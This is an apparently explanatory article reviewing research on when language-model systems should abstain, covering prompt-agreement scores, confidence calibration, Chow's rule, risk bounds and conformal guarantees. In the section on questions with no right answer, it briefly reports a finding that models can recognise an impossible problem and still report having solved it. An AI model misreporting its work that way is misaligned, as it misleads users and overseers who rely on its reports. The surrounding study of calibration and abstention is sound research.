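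Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 AmbigQA questions, some ambiguous and some clear, and on AmbigInst, their own set of tasks with ambiguous or clear instructions. In the table, AUROC is the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
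| Disagreement between model-written clarifications | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Disagreement between the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

They also tried a more ordinary kind of prompt variation, using five sets of worked examples. On AmbigQA, neither the total uncertainty nor the part within prompts had an AUROC above 56%. Prompts apparently have to spell out different readings to reveal ambiguity. The gap between the last two rows suggests that writing good clarifications is the hard part, and some of AmbigQA's ambiguities become clear only after someone checks Wikipedia.

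A system could also paraphrase each clarified question. Disagreement between clarifications would still point to ambiguity, while disagreement among paraphrases of one clarified question would suggest ignorance or sensitivity to wording.

### Subtracting entropy from sensitivity

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose one score for both ambiguous inputs and inputs on which small changes of wording alter the answer. The score is

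SUA = S − λH.

Here S is the sensitivity, the average difference between the model's answer distribution for the original prompt and for its rewordings. H is the entropy of the original distribution, and λ is a constant the developer chooses. The idea is that a model whose answers change easily should also be unsure of them. A high score means the answers change more than the model's expressed uncertainty would suggest. The system abstains if the score is above a threshold.

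The score can be tested on a clear question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and on the ambiguous World Cup question. In the table, the difference between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, one of several measures the method allows. The table also uses natural logarithms, λ = 1 and a threshold of zero.

| How the model answers | S | H | SUA | Decision |
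| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the same answer with certainty in every wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| Splits 95–5 in the original wording and 10–90 in the others | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Abstain |
| Splits 50–50 in every wording | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | Answer |

For the question about Australia, the decisions in the first two rows are sensible, at least if the certain answer is right. The third is not, because the system would release an answer that is no better than a coin toss. This guess even scores as safer than an answer the model gives with certainty in every wording. No threshold can fix that, since any threshold low enough to reject the guess also rejects the certain answer.

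For the World Cup question, the 50–50 split might be between rugby and cricket, and the system would pick one without mentioning the other. In the second row, it would abstain, but its score would be the same as for the question about Australia, so the score wouldn't indicate whether to ask for clarification or find a better source.

An example from the paper has the same problem. The model judges whether "The committee may recommend approval" implies "The proposal will be approved", a question Hiremath and Hiremath regard as ambiguous. After special training, the model has an entropy of 0.61 and a score of 0.08, which is below the threshold, so it answers "neutral". If λ is 1, as the numbers in their other example imply, the sensitivity is 0.69, which means the system answers even though its output depends heavily on the wording.

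Sensitivity and entropy are both reasons to abstain, so an abstention score should add them, just as the entropy formula adds disagreement between prompts to uncertainty within them. Subtracting one from the other makes more sense for checking whether a model's uncertainty rises as much as its instability.

Hiremath and Hiremath report an AUROC of 74.1% for a score that predicts errors in question answering, compared with 65.8% for agreement among repeated answers. But they trained the model to lower this score. Without the extra training objectives, the AUROC was 62.1%, so the training seems to account for the improvement. They also derive a limit on selective risk, but it doesn't follow, because the proof replaces the largest change under any rewording with the average change, which is smaller.

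### Layout and option order

A model's answer can depend on features of the prompt that have nothing to do with the question, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. Sclar and others drew attention to this sensitivity in 2023. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

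Option order can also matter, as GPT-4.1's tendency to avoid option D showed. This sensitivity is partly a symptom of ignorance, because a model that can identify the answer has less reason to rely on an option's position. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same questions eight times and found that every model changed its choice more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Jev, which the paper compares with ordinary language models, changed its choice on 28–30% of easy ten-option questions and 65–67% of hard ones. The increase was smaller for the language models.

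Layout and order therefore need different remedies. Labels and line breaks have little to do with the question, so a developer can choose one layout that works well and use it in every variant. For order, the system can rotate the options so that each appears once in every position. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options when it doesn't know the answer. It will then choose a different answer each time, and the system will rightly abstain. A model that knows the answer but avoids the last position will still choose correctly three times out of four, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7.

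### Equivalent answers counted as different

An evaluation can also exaggerate sensitivity by marking right answers as wrong. A strict grader may accept "Canberra" but reject "It's Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". If one template tends to produce short answers and another long ones, the model's accuracy appears to depend on the template. An abstention system makes a similar mistake when it counts two such answers as a disagreement.

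Hua, Tang and colleagues measured how much apparent prompt sensitivity comes from grading. They tested seven models on six datasets with 12 templates each and always took the most likely output, so that random sampling wouldn't add variation. Conventional grading of multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, which can go wrong if the model was about to write something else first. As an alternative, they let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one.

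On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 under the conventional grader ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, however, a conventional grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

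Nearly all the variation in average accuracy on ARC-Challenge therefore came from grading. But an abstention system has to decide about individual questions, and results on individual questions varied much more than the average did. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates.

| Dataset | Questions with both right and wrong answers across templates |
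| --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 20% |
| MATH | 32% |
| NarrativeQA | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 48% |
| All six | 27% |

The ARC-Challenge answers came from Gemma 2, the same model whose average accuracy barely changed. It answered some questions correctly with one template and incorrectly with another, and these differences cancelled out in the average. The table may also understate disagreement between answers, because it counts a question as consistent even if the model gives 12 different wrong answers.

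This remaining variation is useful for abstention, since every question counted in the table has at least one wrong answer. False disagreement caused by comparing text too strictly is not useful. The remedy is to match answers by meaning, though how much that helps depends on the answers. Cole and colleagues briefly tried using a trained model to judge whether short answers were equivalent, and it did not meaningfully improve calibration over exact matching.

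### Inconsistency in the strongest models

Current models still give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

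The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores fell to an average of 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks the models could do, but not reliably.

Part of the drop would occur even if wording had no effect. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. In practice, answers to the same prompt also vary between runs. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tested models on questions about satellite images, the six leading models answered 5% to 12% of questions correctly in only one or two of three runs.

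The exam may also overstate how often models are inconsistent in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, most of them older than the best ones tested, had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Some variants also change the objects in the question, which can change the right answer, so not all of them are paraphrases.

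### Confidence scores that shift with the prompt

Other confidence scores can also depend on the prompt. If one instruction yields a confidence of 0.82 and another yields 0.77 for the same answer, a system with a threshold of 0.80 will answer under the first instruction and abstain under the second.

Xia and colleagues measured these shifts for ten kinds of confidence score and 11 language models, using their ten versions of the instructions. They compared only prompts that led to equivalent answers, and defined robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence. On two of their datasets, SciQ and PopQA, average robustness was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every kind of score, so confidence typically shifted by 0.01 to 0.11. Shifts of this size matter mainly for questions whose confidence is near the threshold. A developer can limit the problem by setting the threshold with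 the same instructions the system will use, or by averaging the confidence over several versions of the instructions.

More seriously, most of the scores hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. For the model's stated confidence, this gap averaged 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. So a model could say "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in another with almost the same confidence.

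A score that depends only on a question's difficulty, and not on the answer, can still get a good AUROC. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a difficulty between 0 and 1 and scored answers by that number alone. The AUROC was 83%, because hard questions have more wrong answers. Such a score can help a system choose which questions to decline, but not choose between two answers to the same question.

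They did not test agreement scores, because their method compares several answers. An agreement score depends on the answer, except when two answers are tied.

### Questions with no right answer

Sometimes the system should withhold an answer even when the prompts agree on it. The question "Why did Australia move its capital from Sydney to Canberra?" has a false premise, since Sydney was never the national capital. A faithful paraphrase keeps that premise, so every wording may produce the same invented reason.

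In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether ordinary confidence measures detect such questions. He used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each model, he trained simple classifiers on two confidence measures, the average log probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 64% to 84%, but their AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was only 54% to 67%.

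The results were worse on CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some with false premises. The AUROC for detecting a false premise was 50% to 58%, so the models were about as confident with false premises as with sound ones. The exception was a set of questions about invented countries, where one model was less confident about the unfamiliar names. Its confidence separated these questions from ones about real countries with an AUROC of 90%.

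Wagner did not test agreement. But a model tends to repeat a high-probability answer when given the same prompt again, so resampling would probably miss many of the same questions. Rewording the prompt would help only if some wordings led the model to notice the false premise. Even noticing may not be enough. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), whose tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found that models can recognise that a problem is impossible and still report that they solved it.

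A system could use a separate check for whether a question has an answer. Asking the model directly whether the premise was sound worked poorly on CREPE, with an AUROC of 43% to 67%. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises before answering, the model challenged sound ones as readily as false ones. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, at 69% to 73%. On SelfAware they reached 97% to 99%, which is less impressive given that a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 87%.

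Wagner then gave the system two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it could release 75% of the correct answers while staying within set limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. With a single confidence threshold and the same limits, it could release only 31%. The method needs access to the model's internal states.

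## How can a system decide when to abstain?

A confidence score becomes a policy once someone decides how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Chow's rule, named after the engineer whose early work on rejection led to it, does this with a single number. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

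p > 1 − d.

If a wrong answer costs a company £50 and having a person handle the question costs £5, d is £5/£50, or 0.1, and the system should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

The rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the probabilities have to be roughly right. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and others showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors.

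### From agreement to accuracy

Raw agreement is not an estimate of p. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that, for any finite number of prompts, the majority share overstates on average how often the model gives its most likely answer. If a model is equally likely to answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", five answers must split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the majority share averages 0.69 when the true figure is 0.50. More importantly, even a perfect measurement would show only how often the model gives an answer, not how often that answer is right.

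A developer can use labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers, to measure how often answers at each level of agreement are correct. Suppose a system asks a model the original question and five rewordings, returns the answer to the original, and counts how many of the other five answers match it. The developer tests the system on 400 labelled questions, with these invented results.

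| Matching answers | Questions | Wrong | Observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 | 8 | 96% |
| 4 | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 35% |
| 0 | 20 | 17 | 15% |

If d is 0.2, the system should answer when accuracy is above 80%, so it needs at least four matches. On these questions it would make 23 errors and abstain 100 times, for a total loss of 23 + 0.2 × 100 = 43. The loss would be 48 if it answered only when all five matched, and 75 if it answered everything.

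Using the raw score as p would make the system sometimes abstain when it should answer and sometimes answer when it should abstain. Four matches out of five gives a score of 0.8, which does not exceed the threshold of 0.8, so the system would abstain even though it gets 85% of such questions right. If an error is 50 times as bad as abstaining, p must be above 0.98 for the system to answer. It would then answer questions with a raw score of 1.0, although its observed accuracy on them is only 96%.

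Some developers prefer to set a limit on selective risk instead of assigning a penalty to errors. This can give a different policy, because selective risk is an average over everything the system answers. With a limit of 12%, the system could answer at three matches or more, since its selective risk would be 35/340, or 10.3%. But 30% of the answers with exactly three matches are wrong, and Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would withhold them.

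### Allowing for luck

The 200 unanimous answers include 8 errors, an observed risk of 4%. Another 200 questions might have produced 4 errors or 13. To allow for this variation, a developer can calculate the highest true error rate at which 8 or fewer errors in 200 would still have a 5% chance of occurring. This rate, called the exact one-sided 95% upper bound or Clopper–Pearson bound, is 7.1% here. Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, it gives a much looser bound of 12.7%.

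A low limit on risk requires a lot of labelled data. The developer would need about 300 labelled unanimous answers to establish a risk below 1%, even if none of them were wrong.

Trying several thresholds creates a further problem. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with six thresholds the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 30%, and a developer who picks the best-looking threshold may pick that one. There are two common corrections:

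- The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With six, each gets 0.05/6, and the bound for unanimous answers rises from 7.1% to 8.6%.
- Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ each time, but the developer must choose the order in advance, usually strictest first, and stop at the first threshold that fails.

To keep risk below 8%, the developer could use unanimity as the threshold under fixed-sequence testing but not under Bonferroni. With a limit of 10%, both methods allow unanimity but not a threshold of four matches. The observed risk at four or more matches is 7.7%, but its upper bound is about 11% even without a correction. Allowing for chance therefore reduces coverage from 75% to 50%.

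All of these bounds assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose unanimous answers are wrong 2% of the time on geography and 22% of the time on law. If 90% of the labelled questions are about geography and the rest are about law, the overall error rate is 4%, but it rises to 12% if users' questions are split evenly between the two. Labelling more questions in the old proportions would only estimate the 4% more precisely. The bounds also no longer apply if the provider updates the model or the developer changes the program that writes the paraphrases. The developer then needs to label a sample of recent questions and set the threshold again.

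### Methods with a guarantee

Several methods published in 2026 automate this procedure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) let the user set a risk limit. Their method finds the thresholds whose upper bound on risk is within that limit and chooses the one with the highest coverage. The true risk is then within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. It can use any confidence score, so it would work with prompt agreement, although the tests used semantic entropy from ten resampled answers.

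The table shows some of the results on TriviaQA with the exact bound. Dong and Shinnou randomly split the questions into a labelled half and a test half 100 times. Coverage is the average over the splits in which at least one threshold qualified.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage, 5% limit | Splits with no threshold, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Test error, 10% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
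| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | almost 100% | 8.8% |

Average test error stayed below 10% for every model, but the formal guarantee doesn't fully cover these experiments. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, while the experiments use the full δ for each one. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first threshold that fails, but their published algorithm continues. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Vicuna 13B met the 5% limit in only 14 splits, and its average test error in those was 5.5%. Splits that pass a strict limit tend to be those where the labelled questions happened to be easy. The guarantee also depends on how the developer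 defines an error. For TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, so some wrong answers can count as right.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from coverage instead. The user chooses what share of questions to answer, and the method sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the labelled questions' scores. It then derives a lower limit on accuracy from Bayes' rule:

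P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered).

In the 400-question example, the system would get 81.25% of the questions right if it answered them all. With a threshold of four matches, it answers 75% of all questions and 85.2% of those it would get right. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.852 × 0.8125 / 0.75, or 92.3%, on the questions it answers, which matches the observed risk of 7.7%.

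The coverage guarantee is sound, but the accuracy guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof treats accuracy on the labelled questions as the true accuracy. The method also assumes that no two questions have the same score. Agreement scores often tie, so a developer who asked for 60% coverage in the example would get 75%. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were right 75.0% of the time on average, more often than with any competing score. The method's own score requires access to the model's internal states.

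### Telling the model what errors cost

A developer could also put the rewards and penalties in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and gains 0.4 for "I don't know". They also ask for its confidence and add general principles such as truthfulness and humility. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, this lowered the share of questions answered from 97% to 56% and the error rate among the answers from 53% to 36%.

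The model did not follow the payoffs exactly. If its probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 70%. A model that estimated p accurately and answered only above this threshold would have been wrong on fewer than 30% of its answers. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which moves the break-even point from 70% to 99.4%. The error rate barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%.

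*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found the same problem in open models, where changing the threshold stated in the prompt had little effect but changing the wording had a large one. With a stated threshold of 75%, a rule expressed as point penalties led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases of it led to 35% and 10%. Applying a 50% threshold outside the model, to its recalibrated estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, gave 71% accuracy on the 46% of questions it answered.

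Zong and colleagues also tested an external threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence. They chose the threshold using a fifth of PopQA as labelled questions, with a Bonferroni correction for 101 candidate thresholds. With a risk limit of 30%, the system answered 43% of the remaining questions and got 24% of those wrong. With a limit of 20%, it answered 16% and got 14% of those wrong. With a limit of 10%, no threshold qualified, so the system abstained on every question.

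### Few levels and a minimum risk

Five comparisons give six possible scores, so the developer has only six thresholds to choose from. In the 400-question example, relaxing the threshold from four matches to three raises coverage from 75% to 85% and risk from 7.7% to 10.3%, and no threshold falls between these two. The system could get closer to a 10% limit by answering a random seven-eighths of the questions with exactly three matches, but then it might answer one user and abstain for another whose answer is equally reliable.

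Stated confidence is often just as coarse. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on up to three yes/no datasets each. They found that a single stated confidence typically gave only six usable thresholds. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases they tried.

Weighting each answer by the model's confidence in it gives finer scores without more calls. According to *NoisyCoconut* (2026), a 2025 method by Taubenfeld and others does this and also needs fewer samples. For example, if two answers of "Canberra" have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and one of "Sydney" has 0.4, Canberra's weighted share is 1.7/2.1, or 0.81, instead of 2/3.

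More levels of agreement don't help with unanimous errors. If 10% of unanimous answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold, unanimity, leaves a risk of 10%.

Unanimous agreement would be a safe signal if a model's errors were always scattered. Khanbayov and Kurban describe this scatter with a number L, defined so that the most common wrong answer gets at most 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. If L is 2, no wrong answer can have a probability above 50%, so an answer that the model gives more than half the time must be right. If L is 1, all the errors may be identical, and no level of agreement can prove that an answer is right. They tested models that read images by redrawing the same chart in different styles. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. The median can't be used as a guarantee, because half of those questions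 had a lower L.

Going below the minimum risk requires evidence other than the votes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, describe ProbeGuard, an addition to a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers to each question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight agreed at once on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. ProbeGuard checks these answers in two ways:

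1. It measures whether the conclusions of the eight written explanations imply one another.
2. It asks the model for search queries that would support a different answer, retrieves the documents they find, and has the model answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt.

The counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers on three datasets, but only 3% to 6% of right ones. Together, the two checks separated right from wrong unanimous answers on MedQA with an AUROC of 68.5%.

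With a risk limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, but answering all of them would also have met the limit, with a risk of 13.4%. ProbeGuard met a stricter limit of 10% only when Wang and colleagues increased the number of labelled unanimous questions to 875, and then it answered 22% of the unanimous questions with a risk of 6.5%. The second check is also slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers.

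The study also shows why one threshold may not suit every kind of question. When the team combined labelled questions from MedQA with medical questions from MMLU-Pro, another exam dataset, no threshold qualified at any limit, because unanimous answers had different error rates on the two datasets.

### Which answer to return, and what to do otherwise

When the agreement threshold is strict, the answer to the original prompt is usually also the most common answer, so it rarely matters which one the system returns. When they differ, the developer can use the labelled questions to check how often the most common answer is right. The developer has to set the threshold for whichever answer the system will return, because accuracy at the same level of agreement may differ between the two.

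A system can do other things with a doubtful answer besides withholding it. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, such as giving a best guess with a warning. Chow's reasoning extends to any number of options, with the system estimating the expected loss of each and choosing the lowest. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of 0.20. Releasing an answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected loss of 0.40. If running a stronger model adds a loss of 0.05 and it is right on 90% of such questions, its total expected loss is 0.15, so the system should use it. The 90% has to be measured on questions where the first model's answer was doubtful, which are probably harder than average. If the stronger model is right on only 75% of them, its total expected loss is 0.30 and asking a person is better.

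The best option also depends on why the answers disagree. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user what it means. If the model lacks a fact, a retrieved source may supply it. If the question has a false premise, the system should challenge that premise, even if the answers agree.

Wagner's separate thresholds for unanswerable questions and wrong answers fit this approach, since each failure calls for a different response. In those tests, the limits were 15% for the rate of answering unanswerable questions and 50% for the rate of wrong answers. The 50% limit is very loose, but a stricter one was hard to meet because the models were right on only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions. On CREPE, four of the five models could meet a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises, but they then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

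### Counting the calls

A system can ask each question in two wordings first and add more only if the answers differ, rather than always using five. To see what this saves and misses, suppose a system gets 1,000 questions. On 500, the model gives the same answer to every wording. On the other 500, each wording independently gets one of two answers with equal probability, so any answer the system releases is a random pick between the two.

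| Design | Calls | Questions answered | Coin tosses among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask once and always answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ask twice, abstain if the answers differ | 2,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Ask twice, add three if they differ, then require four of five to match | 2,750 | 813 | 313 |
| Ask up to five times, abstain at the first mismatch | 3,938 | 531 | 31 |
| Always ask five times, require unanimity | 5,000 | 531 | 31 |

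The last two designs make the same decisions, but the first of them saves about a fifth of the calls by stopping at the first mismatch, which rules out unanimity. Stopping after two matching answers saves more calls but accepts eight times as many coin-toss answers.

A system can stop collecting answers once the remaining ones couldn't change its decision. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) applies this principle to a system that combines scores from audio, video and text. The system requests the text score only if the first two scores disagree or either is weak. Because it needs just two strong scores that agree, it always makes the same decision as it would with all three. Similarly, a rule that needs two matching answers out of three can skip the third prompt when the first two match. For yes/no questions, that rule would never abstain, because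 two of any three answers must match.

These counts exclude the calls needed to write the paraphrases. If one call produces all the paraphrases for a question, each design except the first needs up to 1,000 more calls. Fixed variations of the template avoid these extra calls.

Passing doubtful questions to a stronger model can cost more than checking them. If each call to the stronger model costs as much as ten ordinary calls, sending it all 1,000 questions costs the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary calls. Asking each question twice and passing on the 250 with different answers costs 4,500. Asking up to five times and passing on 469 costs about 8,630, a saving of only 14%.

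### Combining agreement with other signals

A logistic regression can combine agreement with stated confidence or token probability. It computes

z = b₀ + b₁ × agreement + b₂ × confidence

and converts z to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The developer fits the three numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ to labelled questions. Suppose they come out as −4, 3 and 4.

| Agreement | Stated confidence | z | Estimated chance of being right |
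| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 80% |

The first two answers are unanimous, but with d = 0.2 the system would release one and withhold the other. A threshold on agreement alone could not separate them. The combined score also takes many more values, so the developer has more thresholds to choose from. If the fit is good, the developer can use the output directly in Chow's rule. To guarantee a risk limit, the developer needs a second set of labelled questions not used in the fitting.

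Such a model doesn't need much data. Pedapati and colleagues, whose classifier combines agreement under several kinds of prompt change, compared training sets of 250 and 1,000 questions. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 92% with 250 questions and 96% with 1,000. Across all four models and four question-answering datasets, the AUROC was between zero and seven points lower with the smaller set. With 1,000 questions, the expected calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.06.

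If a provider hides its model's token probabilities, another model's can partly replace them. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) took answers from GPT-4 and probabilities from an open model such as Llama 2. It measured selective answering by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, on which random guessing scores about 73%. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%. Mixing in the other model's probabilities raised this to 83.4%, and adding agreement among repeated answers gave the best result, 84.6%. The models are old and the gains are modest, but each signal seems to have improved the score.

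The best weights for combining signals can differ between unanimous and divided answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MedQA, the log probability of the response had an AUROC of 40% over all questions, worse than chance, but 68% among the unanimous ones. Adding it to ProbeGuard's two checks raised their AUROC on unanimous answers from 68.5% to 73%. A single weight for all questions could hide this difference, so a developer might fit separate weights for unanimous answers if they include enough labelled errors.

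Combining more signals can also make a good score worse. Sun and colleagues asked models for a confidence with each of ten paraphrased prompts and combined the ten values with logistic regression. The combined score ranked the two possible labels better than a single stated confidence in only 9 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and it required ten times as many calls. Most of the gains were with weaker models. Before adopting the extra prompts, a developer can fit the regression with and without them and compare coverage at the same risk limit on held-out questions.

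## What have tests of abstention by agreement found?

Nearly every test finds that a model's answers are right more often when they agree with one another, but that alone doesn't make agreement a good rule for abstaining. A rule that abstains on many questions will let through few wrong answers even if it chooses those questions badly, so a fair test compares rules at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Few published tests do this, but several report enough detail for readers to make the comparison.

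### Comparing rules at equal coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model therefore gives a wrong answer to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second model might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

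They also point out that even withholding answers at random reduces the share of questions that get a wrong answer. For a rule that leaves the answers themselves unchanged, their analysis reduces to

selective risk = (e − (1 − c) × w) / c,

where e is the error rate with no abstention, c is the coverage, and w is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions and the system withholds a quarter of its answers. If it picks them at random, w is 20% and the selective risk stays at 20%, although only 15% of all questions now get a wrong answer. If 60% of the withheld answers were wrong, the selective risk falls to 6.7%. At a given coverage, two rules applied to the same answers can differ only in w.

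Agreement among resampled answers is a good signal of which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues compared it with TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested three open models on three sets of factual questions, and set the threshold for each confidence score so that the model answered the same share of questions as with TruthRL. On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy, which measures how much resampled answers differ in meaning, were wrong. This was about the same as for TruthRL (84.3%) and far more than for the answer's log probability (59.5%). A smaller share of the answers given with TruthRL were wrong, though, because its training also led the model to answer more questions correctly.

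Two abstention rules can't always be compared at the same coverage (the share of questions answered) if one relies on a coarse score. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), no threshold on semantic entropy brought coverage as low as the competing rule's, presumably because too many questions tied for the lowest entropy.

### Rewording questions about images

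Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested abstention on models that answer questions about photos. One way to detect an unreliable answer is to check whether it changes when the network's internal representation of the input is changed slightly. Users of a commercial model can't change that representation directly, but Khan and Fu argue that they can reword the question instead, because a good model represents sentences with the same meaning as nearby points.

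The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the original question and record its answer.
2. Give the photo and that answer, but not the original question, to a smaller model trained to write questions that the answer would fit.
3. Ask the original model up to five of the new questions.
4. Count how many produce the recorded answer.

The question writer starts from the model's own answer, so its questions can reveal that answer. One new question for the answer "scissors" was "what are the scissors being used for?" If the model had mistaken pliers for scissors, a question like this might lead it to repeat the mistake and make a wrong answer look reliable.

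The same design can also expose errors. When Khan and Fu gave the question writer a photo of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it produced "what animals are in the water?" A model that had answered "unicorns" to the original question would probably answer this one differently. Other new questions have little to do with the original, so a model can be right about both and still seem inconsistent. Khan and Fu call the questions "pseudo-rephrasings" and argue that they only need to have the same answer as the original. They did not compare these questions with faithful paraphrases, so the overall effect on agreement is unclear.

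Their main results are for BLIP, a model with about 200 million parameters, on OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge beyond what the photo shows. They ranked answers by BLIP's confidence, first for all questions and then only for those where all five new questions produced the original answer. At a selective risk of 20%, coverage was 25% of all questions and 44% of the unanimous group.

The 44% overstates the improvement because it is a share of only the unanimous questions, which made up about 40% of the total. A system that required unanimity would therefore answer about 18% of all questions (0.44 × 0.40). The last column of the table shows the same conversion at other levels of risk.

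| Selective risk | Coverage of all questions, confidence only | Coverage within the unanimous group | The same answers as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| 15% | 18% | 31% | 12% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% | 18% |
| 30% | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| 40% | 61% | 95% | 38% |

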